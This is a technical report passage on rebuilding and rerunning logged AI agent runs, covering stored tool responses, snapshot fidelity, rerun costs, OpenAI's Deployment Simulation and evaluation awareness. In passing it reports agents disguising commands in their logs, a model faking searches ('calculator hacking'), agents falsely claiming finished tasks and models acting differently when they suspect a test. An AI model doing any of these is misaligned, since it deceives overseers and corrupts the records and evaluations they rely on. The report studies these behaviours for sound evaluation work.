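If nobody saved a copy of the original files and software, it may be possible to rebuild them from the log. *Trace2Eval* (2026) does this for coding agents. AI agents reconstruct the files and software, then replay the recorded tool calls in their original order. Another model compares each result with the recorded one, and the agents use the differences to correct the reconstruction. The replay tests only what the original agent touched. If an edited agent opens a file that the original never opened, the log may not show what was in it.

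If the stand-in payment tool returns "paid" for every request, it omits the real tool's check for repeated invoice numbers. It also has to record each payment in the copied ledger, or an agent that checks its own work will conclude that the payment failed.

### Why stored responses run out

Stored responses are cheaper than a copy and carry no risk of sending money. They work when the agent makes the same calls as before, but an engineer edits a run to see whether the agent will act differently. In the protocol for the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), Khatchadourian warns that a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent makes different calls, and says there should be an explicit rule for calls that match no stored response.

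Khatchadourian's data show that this can happen without any edit. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each, using simulated tools. In 26 per cent of cases it called the same tools in the same order all three times, and in 56 per cent it used the same set of tools, ignoring order and repetition. In one case, where a trade had a negative price, the model looked up earlier fixes twice in the first run and called a tool to alert a person. In the other two runs, it looked up earlier fixes three times and alerted nobody. Responses stored from the first run would have run out at the third lookup, even though the model decided to quarantine the record every time.

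A larger change makes a log obsolete much faster. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) had one model start a programming task and another take over partway through, using versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 14 billion parameters. When the swap came 30 per cent of the way through the original run, the new model's first action differed from the logged one about three-quarters of the time. After taking over, the larger model reproduced on average only 3 per cent of the remaining logged actions before departing from them, and the smaller model reproduced 8 per cent. When the original model continued instead, the smaller model reproduced 27 per cent and the larger one 74 per cent.

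Gonuguntla also tried to predict the results of the swaps from existing logs, assuming that the new model would do as well as it had when it started the same task itself. The method predicted failure for all three swaps that succeeded, and the two swaps it predicted would succeed both failed. There are only five such cases because these small models solved at most 3 per cent of the tasks unaided, so the evidence about success is much weaker than the evidence that the runs diverged.

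The way the software matches calls to stored responses can also introduce errors. *Chronicle* (2026) returns each tool's recorded results in their original order. It raises an error if the agent makes more or fewer calls than before, but doesn't detect a change of order. Suppose the invoice agent originally searched the ledger by supplier and then by invoice number. If the edited agent searches in the opposite order, each search gets the other's result and no error appears. Matching on the full request, as ActiveGraph does, avoids this mistake but treats any change in wording as a new request.

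The way an engineer treats calls with no stored response can bias the result. Suppose that in the logged run the agent queried the ledger, found an earlier payment and held the bill. The engineer deletes the instruction to check the ledger and reruns the task with stored responses. In about 60 per cent of the reruns, the agent goes straight to payment, and the software stops because the log contains no response from the payment tool. If the engineer discards those reruns, only the ones in which the agent checked the ledger anyway remain, and nearly all of them succeed. The instruction then looks unnecessary because the engineer has excluded every rerun in which its absence mattered. The engineer should count the stopped reruns and report them as unknown, or repeat the test with a frozen copy.

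### NovaFabric's replay test

Replays can also stall on network connections and similar steps. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric on ten recorded scenarios in which agents decide whether to release a piece of software. The replay was supposed to use stored responses, and it made no live model calls in any scenario. Only two of the ten finished within the 300-second limit, and the other eight stalled on such steps.

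The replays stalled because NovaFabric supplied the stored model responses but never the stored tool responses, so the programs tried to contact the original machines. Seyedkazemi Ardebili confirmed this with a recording that contained one model call and one remote-connection call. The replay used the stored response for the model call but attempted a real connection for the other. This probably explains the other stalled scenarios too, although the confirmation involved only one recording. Nobody had edited these agents, so the failures came from a gap in the software rather than from new requests by the agents.

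The gap is also a safety problem. If the machines had been reachable, a replay that its user mistook for a recording could have run commands on them, unless its permission settings prevented this. NovaFabric sorts tools by what they can change, from read-only calls to actions with outside effects, and requires explicit permission for the riskier ones. The invoice agent's ledger query would be read-only, while a payment would have an outside effect.

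Seyedkazemi Ardebili's second report, also called *NovaFabric* (October 2026), describes a version that returns stored results for some kinds of tool. By default, this version stops with an error if a call matches no recorded response or if a recorded response goes unused. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the ten-scenario test with it.

### Identical snapshots that behaved differently

A snapshot can appear complete and still leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured this with AgentCE-Bench, a set of planning tasks in which tools can fail at random. They saved snapshots partway through the tasks and computed a fingerprint of each to detect any difference in the saved contents. With random failures switched off, every snapshot passed this check. The check also caught all 45 errors they planted in the snapshots.

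They then made tools fail 5 or 20 per cent of the time and compared continuations from 24 states. A fixed program, rather than a language model, made the correct next call each time and retried after a failure, so any difference had to come from the environment.

| How the researchers continued the task | States that diverged from the live run, 5% failures | 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| New run from the beginning with the same random seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
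| State rebuilt by re-executing the recorded actions | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot with the same random seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored snapshot plus the position in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The program decides whether a tool fails by taking the next number from a stream of random numbers fixed by the seed. If the live run had used 40 numbers when the researchers saved the snapshot, its next call used the 41st. The snapshot didn't record this position, so the restored copy started from a different place in the stream, and a tool that had worked in the live run could fail in the copy. Once the researchers also saved and restored the position, every continuation matched.

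Comparing restored copies with each other would not have revealed the fault. Five copies of each seeded snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states because they all started from the same wrong position. Checking the final grades would not have revealed it either. The program retried each failed call up to ten times, so the copies' grades always matched the live run's.

The stream position matters when an engineer is studying one particular run, because the rerun needs the same tool failures. An engineer estimating a success rate can use other random failures, but should give each rerun its own seed, or every rerun will have the same pattern of failures.

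Pakhomov and Nijkamp found another kind of hidden state in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. They tried to restore its database by copying the saved files back, but the program kept using an old version in memory and ignored the files without reporting an error. A fingerprint of the restored contents revealed the problem.

### What counts as the same run

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied 147 old AppWorld runs in which a 2024 version of GPT-4o acted by writing short programs that use the apps. They took all 71 failed runs and re-executed the recorded programs in a fresh copy of the environment, without calling a model. One setup used the declared settings, including the random seed, and the other also reset the random number generator to that seed before every step. They replayed each run twice under each setup, for 284 attempts in total.

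A run qualified only if both replay attempts reproduced everything the programs printed, matched all 12 files of database changes byte for byte, and received the same verdict and test counts from the automatic checker. Under the declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs qualified, and with the random resets, 68 did. The gap was much smaller when the comparison covered less.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Randomness reset at every step |
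|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Of the 29 runs that failed the strict test under the declared settings, 25 first differed in the printed expiry time of a login token, a temporary credential that the environment generates partly at random. Liu and Lu let these 25 runs continue, and 24 ended with the same database and verdict. The remaining run was too slow to finish and is also the unknown case in the lower two rows of the table. The other four of the 29 had different database contents, including text messages and password-reset codes, although the text and the verdict matched.

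Ignoring the expiry times and accepting the 24 runs is reasonable when software re-executes a fixed list of actions. A live agent, however, reads the printed text and might log in again because a token looks close to expiry. Liu and Lu did not test this, and they caution that hiding the text has not been proven to work for live agents.

Even the strict test missed a difference in hidden state. One run with 20 logins passed in both kinds of replay, and its database ended up the same. Liu and Lu then added a request for a password-reset code. Both copies reported success and printed the same response, but they stored different codes because their random number generators were in different positions. The codes matched once the researchers aligned the generators. The difference was harmless because either code would have worked.

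The replays of the same run also differed in their login tokens. With the random resets, all 20 logins produced the same token, as in the archived log, while the declared settings produced 20 different ones. The run had printed only the first token, so comparing the printed text could not reveal this. Liu and Lu then had the program log out and try to use the first token again. It still worked in the replay with 20 tokens, and the program added a playlist, but it failed in the replay with a single token because logging out had cancelled it.

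The archived log suggests that the random resets came closer to the original, but Liu and Lu do not claim that resetting is correct in general. They could not determine how the original software handled randomness. Their results also come from one old version of one environment, and they left out the 76 successful runs. This omission matters for the bottom row of the table. Because there are many ways to fail a task, a slightly faulty restoration is likely to leave a failed run failed, but it may more easily turn a successful run into a failure.

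### Testing the restored run before the edit

Before making any edit, an engineer should therefore restore the environment, continue the run unchanged and compare it with the original. The engineer should also report what the comparison covered, because "the replay matched" could mean that the snapshots had the same fingerprint, that the tools returned the same results or that the task got the same grade. Liu and Lu's figures show how much the apparent success of a replay can depend on which of these is compared.

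Earlier comparisons used an unedited rerun from the same restored copy as a control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that starting the edited and unedited reruns from one restored copy makes the comparison between them fair. However, only a comparison with the original run shows that the copy represents the situation the engineer set out to study.

Without that check, the engineer testing the invoice agent could take a snapshot that leaves out the payment tool's list of processed invoice numbers, perhaps because the list is on a separate server. The restored tool would then accept every repeated invoice. Suppose the agent handles 95 per cent of duplicates correctly with the instruction and 40 per cent without it. The comparison is fair and the 55-point loss is real, but only for a company whose payment tool has no duplicate check. In the actual company, deleting the instruction would lose 5.5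 points.

Comparing success rates would be a slow way to find the fault, because distinguishing 95 per cent from the usual 99.5 takes about 200 runs of each setup. Checking the tool's responses is much quicker. The engineer can take a logged call in which the tool rejected a repeated invoice and send it to the restored copy. If the copy accepts the invoice, it is missing something. Re-executing recorded calls needs no model, so it costs little even for a long run.

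Gonuguntla re-executed 11,702 recorded commands to rebuild the state before each swap, and 99.99 per cent of the return codes, the numbers that report whether a command succeeded, matched the originals. Mismatches occurred in only one of the 708 rebuilt runs. This test was weaker than the figure suggests, because a command can succeed and still print something different. Gonuguntla also let the original model continue from each rebuilt state, and none of these 359 runs changed from success to failure or the reverse.

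*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared the output itself. Its agents ran chemistry simulations, and the researchers rebuilt 131 runs by repeating the earlier file changes and simulations in order. In 115, the log held the complete simulation report, and the new report matched it after the researchers standardised file paths, timings and separator lines. The other 16 logs held only the beginning and end of the report, so the researchers could not compare those reports in full. They reported the two groups separately.

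An engineer who finds a mismatch may still be able to use the rerun. If only the expiry times differ and the agent never reads them, the engineer can note the difference and go ahead with the comparison. If the ledger or the payment tool responds differently, the engineer should repair the copy first, because the test of the ledger instruction depends on both.

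## The cost of reproducing context

An engineer can repair a faulty copy only if the company kept enough data from the original run to compare it with. Storing that data takes space and may conflict with the privacy of the people in it, and every rerun costs money. These constraints limit which runs can be studied and who can study them.

### What to keep

To restart the invoice agent partway through a payment, an engineer needs more than the conversation.

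| What to keep | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| The context at every model call, word for word | The model decides from this text, so a summary of it would be an edit |
| The names and descriptions of the tools | The model reads them as part of its context |
| The exact model version and its settings | Another version may decide differently |
| The harness code | It assembles each request and handles errors |
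| Files, databases and the memory of running programs | The tools' results depend on them |

The text of a run's context takes little space to store. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a 10-kilobyte web page is about 2,500 tokens, or four bytes a token. If a run makes 100 model calls and its context grows evenly to 100,000 tokens, storing every request in full would take about 20 megabytes, while storing only what each call added would take 0.4 megabytes. For 10,000 such runs a month, the totals would be 200 gigabytes and 4 gigabytes. The shorter record is enough if the harness always adds to the end of the previous request. If the harness summarises or drops old messages to shorten the context, the company has to store the request the harness sent.

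The model may also have read text that isn't in a company's record of what it sent. When a request includes tools, Anthropic adds its own instructions for using them, which take up 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. A change to these instructions would be hidden state.

An agent may also be able to falsify its own record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, reports that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. Software the agent cannot access should therefore write the log.

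Privacy limits reruns more than storage does. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), regenerates replies in past ChatGPT conversations with a new model to forecast how that model will behave after release. The researchers used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise and requests from other companies' software, and their own software removed identifying information before any evaluation. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files. An agent that pays a company's bills would normally fall into one of the excluded groups, so the company would have to study it from its own records.

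Removing identifying details also changes the context. In the story about Captain Lyra, changing one name was enough to give her a different ending. The damage could be worse for the invoice agent, because blanking out supplier names and invoice numbers would remove the details that reveal a duplicate. The company could instead give each supplier an invented name, use it consistently on the bills and in the ledger, and check that reruns with no other changes still give the usual results. Or it could do the reruns while it still has the original records, then keep only the success rates.

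### The price of a rerun

A model provider charges for every token the model reads and writes, and an agent's model reads its whole context again at each call. In the 100-call run, the first call reads 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 100,000, for a total of

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens.

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the input costs $20.20. If the model writes 1,000 tokens per call, the output costs $2.00, and the whole run costs $22.20. Doubling the run to 200 calls would raise the price to about $84, because later calls cost more.

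Testing ten edits and an unedited baseline 30 times each takes 330 runs and costs about $7,300. If all the edits concern the last 20 calls, the engineer can fork each run after call 80 and pay for only those calls. Each forked run costs $7.64, so all 330 cost about $2,500. Forking is a narrower test, as is any deletion partway through a run.

Most providers set their prices as if the model processes each request from scratch. With prompt caching, the provider can instead store its calculations for the beginning of a request and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store these calculations for Opus 5.5 and $0.20 per million to reuse them.

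| | Standard price | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| One full run | $22.20 | $3.50 |
| 330 full runs | $7,300 | $1,150 |
| 330 runs forked after call 80 | $2,500 | $290 |
| One question to the agent at the end of its run | $0.42 | $0.04 |

The figures with caching are best cases. Stored material lasts five minutes, or an hour at a storage price of $8 per million tokens, so a tool that takes ten minutes to respond can cancel the saving. An edit near the start of the context also invalidates the stored calculations for everything after it, so the engineer has to store the first 80,000 tokens again for each edited version. This costs only $0.40 per version if all 30 of its reruns share the stored copy, which is possible if one starts slightly before the rest.

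Anthropic also halves its prices for requests that can wait, but not for agents it hosts. An engineer with a separate harness could send call 81 of all 330 reruns as one batch, wait for the replies, run the tools and then send call 82. This would take 20 rounds, which is acceptable if the results aren't needed until the following week.

At either price, asking the agent one question costs thousands of times less than the full set of reruns. If the engineer drops five of the ten edits after reading the log and a few of the agent's answers, they save $3,330 at the standard price for full runs.

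The invoice agent is much cheaper to test because its task is short. If it makes five calls, its context grows evenly to 10,000 tokens, and it writes 200 tokens per call, one run costs 14 cents at the standard price. Detecting the effect of the ledger instruction took about 160 runs of each version, which would cost $45 in total. Even the 9,400 runs needed to detect a doubling of a very low failure rate would cost about $1,300. The main expense for a task like this is probably the engineer's time spent building a faithful copy of the ledger and the payment tool.

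### Saving the state instead of rebuilding it

Forking after call 80 requires the environment as it was at that moment. An engineer can restore a snapshot or repeat the recorded commands, which takes time but needs no model. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods for coding agents, which work in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can change files and run programs.

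A snapshot of a sandbox has to capture its files and the memory of its running programs at the same moment. If an engineer restores only the files, a running program may still hold the contents of a file that no longer exists, and if the engineer restores only the memory, the program will act on files that have changed since the snapshot. Memory may also hold state such as the position in a stream of random numbers, which was missing from the snapshots that Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested.

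DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot. In the coding runs Dong and colleagues examined, one step changed on average about 12 per cent of the memory and 0.005 per cent of the files. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the layer the agent has been writing to and puts an empty one on top for later changes. To restore them, it switches back to the older set of layers. To save the memory, it makes a frozen copy of the running program that shares its contents with the original until one of them changes something.

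DeltaBox takes a snapshot in 10.83 milliseconds, and this doesn't delay the agent because it happens while the model is generating its next reply. Restoring a snapshot takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with about 0.4 and 0.6 seconds for two systems that copy whole virtual machines and 14.2 seconds for repeating the earlier commands. Almost half of those 14.2 seconds went on restarting the agent's software and reloading its data.

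Faster restoration saves no tokens. For the 330 forked runs, restoring by repeating the commands would take about 78 minutes of machine time, against less than a second with DeltaBox. But each run then waits for 20 model replies, so cutting each restoration from half a second to two milliseconds would hardly shorten the study. Fast snapshots matter more when the reruns are short and numerous. An engineer who redraws each of 100 steps 30 times needs 3,000 restorations, which take nearly 12 hours at 14.2 seconds each. In DeltaBox's intended use, where an agent tries several approaches and keeps backing up, saving and restoring took 1 to 2 per cent of the total time, compared with 39 to 51 per cent with the other systems.

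Snapshots still take up space. When Dong and colleagues kept every frozen copy, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots. DeltaBox can skip snapshots for steps that only read files, which made up 77 per cent of the snapshots in one test, and can discard states that the agent will never return to. Somebody who wants to explain a run months later cannot know in advance which states will matter, and so would have to keep the slower copies that DeltaBox writes to disk.

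DeltaBox also can't undo changes made outside the sandbox. Dong and colleagues give writing to a remote database as an example. The invoice agent's payments also take effect outside the sandbox, so the agent still needs the stand-in payment tool.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Deployment Simulation limits the work by regenerating only one reply per conversation. The researchers pick a random user message from recent traffic, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks that reply for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each behaviour is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. The researchers later run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

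Regenerating one reply in a conversation with a different model is, in this report's terms, an edited rerun that swaps the model for a single step, and it is cheap. If the average conversation is 5,000 tokens long and the reply takes 1,000, each reply would cost four cents at Opus 5.5 prices, and 200,000 replies would cost $8,000, about the same as 330 full agent runs. Having a model check the replies would cost extra.

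Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models in the GPT-5 series. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, the newest, for which the team had publicly registered its forecasts. The team filed the first set in March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and filed a second set on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day.

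OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecasting error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15, or between 6 and 7. Some errors were far larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

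An error of a factor of 1.5 is less impressive when compared with a forecast that needs no reruns. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on average by the measure that the team had registered. In the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least half, the simulation was closer in 8. That comparison favours the simulation, since a no-change forecast always misses by a factor of 1.5 or more in such cases, and nobody knows beforehand which they will be. The stronger evidence for the simulation is that it predicted the direction of these larger changes correctly 84 per cent of the time across the releases, which a no-change forecast cannot do.

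The team also traced the errors by having GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. For some behaviours the regenerated replies didn't match real use, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. If the simulated conditions had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated the replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, and say they have since corrected this. The other, smaller source of error was that people had begun to ask different things.

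OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The limit follows from the sample size, since a behaviour at that rate would appear once on average in 200,000 replies and not at all 37 per cent of the time. Regenerating one reply also leaves out what the user and the model would have done next. The researchers found no meaningful improvement in early trials with several turns, but those trials concerned how often a chatbot misbehaves. If an agent skips the ledger check at step 2 and pays the duplicate at step 3, a study that stopped after one model call would miss the payment.

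The 20 behaviours are all faults, but the conversations are an ordinary sample of use, most of which presumably goes well. OpenAI notes that the method could estimate any property of a model's behaviour. A company could rerun the same saved conversations with one instruction deleted, instead of with a different model, and count the correct replies.

### Imitating the tools

Chat replies need few tools, but a coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change things outside the conversation. The researchers could not restore every outside service to its earlier state, and running an unreleased model on live systems might cause the damage they were trying to predict. They therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, imitate the tools by writing the response each one would probably have given to the agent's command.

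They tried this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's employees had used GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. All the runs came from traffic for which OpenAI still had the complete state of the code. To measure realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the start of a run and two versions of its final turn, one real and one with imitated tools, and had to pick the real one. If the imitation were perfect, the judge would pick it half the time. With no help for the imitating model, the judge picked the imitation in only 11.6 per cent of comparisons. The researchers then gave the model four kinds of extra access.

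| Extra access | What it adds | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | Repeated calls get the recorded result, including any temporary failure | Helps less when the new model takes a different route |
| The code as it was at the time, in a sandbox | The imitator can run the command and return the real result | Only for commands that need no network or outside service |
| A searchable collection of past calls and results | Shows what a given tool's responses look like | Other runs' results, not this one's |
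| Read-only access to network services | Shows what a service would probably return | The service may have changed since |

Each kind seemed to help separately, and with all four the imitation won 49.5 per cent of the comparisons. When GPT-5.4 reran its own earlier work this way, it also misbehaved at rates roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. This is better evidence because it concerns what the agent did.

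The judge's failure to tell the versions apart shows that the imitated results were plausible, not that they were correct. The difference matters for the invoice agent because a made-up ledger result of "no earlier payment" looks as realistic as a true one, and would lead the agent to pay the duplicate. An imitator with access to the original run could cause a subtler error. If the edited agent searches the ledger in a new way, the imitator may base its response on the original search result, so that the agent reaches the same decision and the edit seems harmless. The engineer should run ledger queries on a real copy of the ledger and use imitation only for things like a supplier's reply to an email.

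### Whether the model recognises a replay

Models sometimes behave differently when a task looks like a test. If the invoice agent takes more care in a test, its reruns will make it look more reliable than it is. To measure how recognisable different kinds of test are, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 finished conversations and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation.

GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as evaluations. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of standard tests, such as sets of programming problems, as evaluations. Its reasoning suggests that it usually recognised these tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

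The researchers also searched the reasoning the model wrote as it replied. This reasoning mentioned possible oversight or grading in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, compared with 0.84 to 76 per cent in the various groups of standard tests. It mentioned being in a test of the model's alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend, in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of the tests designed to measure alignment. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

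That is good evidence that saved conversations make a less obvious test than invented ones. It is weaker evidence about reruns in general, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which it had written the earlier replies. A new model might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style. The conversations also came from ChatGPT, not from the coding runs with imitated tools. A model may also suspect a test without saying so in writing.

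An engineer can check a copied environment the same way, by showing a model a mix of real and copied runs and asking which are which. A supplier named "Test Company 1" or a payment tool that returns "simulated payment successful" would reveal the copy, and both are easy to fix before paying for hundreds of reruns.

### Who can rerun

The company that owns the invoice agent has its log, its ledger and access to the model. Outsiders usually have only the model, if it is public. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could still forecast misbehaviour using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their conversations. The researchers had five newer models write a new last reply in about 100,000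 of these conversations.

The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models was better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Outsiders normally can't see a model's full reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the checks without it. For behaviours involving deception or similar faults, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, though forecasts of whether a model hides its uncertainty became much worse.

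The method worked badly for agents' tasks. For six behaviours tied to such tasks, including claiming to have finished one, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had at most two messages from the user, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked how accurate the forecasts were, because that required the private data that the public data was meant to replace.

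Public data doesn't help explain a particular event. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, published a proposal for independent investigations after incidents in which agents act against people's intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts, or the environments themselves, to reconstruct what happened, and the chance to interview staff. METR wants to know, among other things, whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances, which a transcript alone can't show.

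When METR's investigators examined the hacking incident that summer, they had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand transcripts. METR reports that a small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report.

An ordinary dispute has the same problem on a smaller scale. A supplier that claims the invoice agent wrongly held its bill can't rerun the task on its own, even if the agent uses a public model. The company would have to provide the log and a copy of that day's ledger, which contains other suppliers' payments. If the company kept that copy, an auditor both sides trust could do the reruns without showing the ledger to the supplier.
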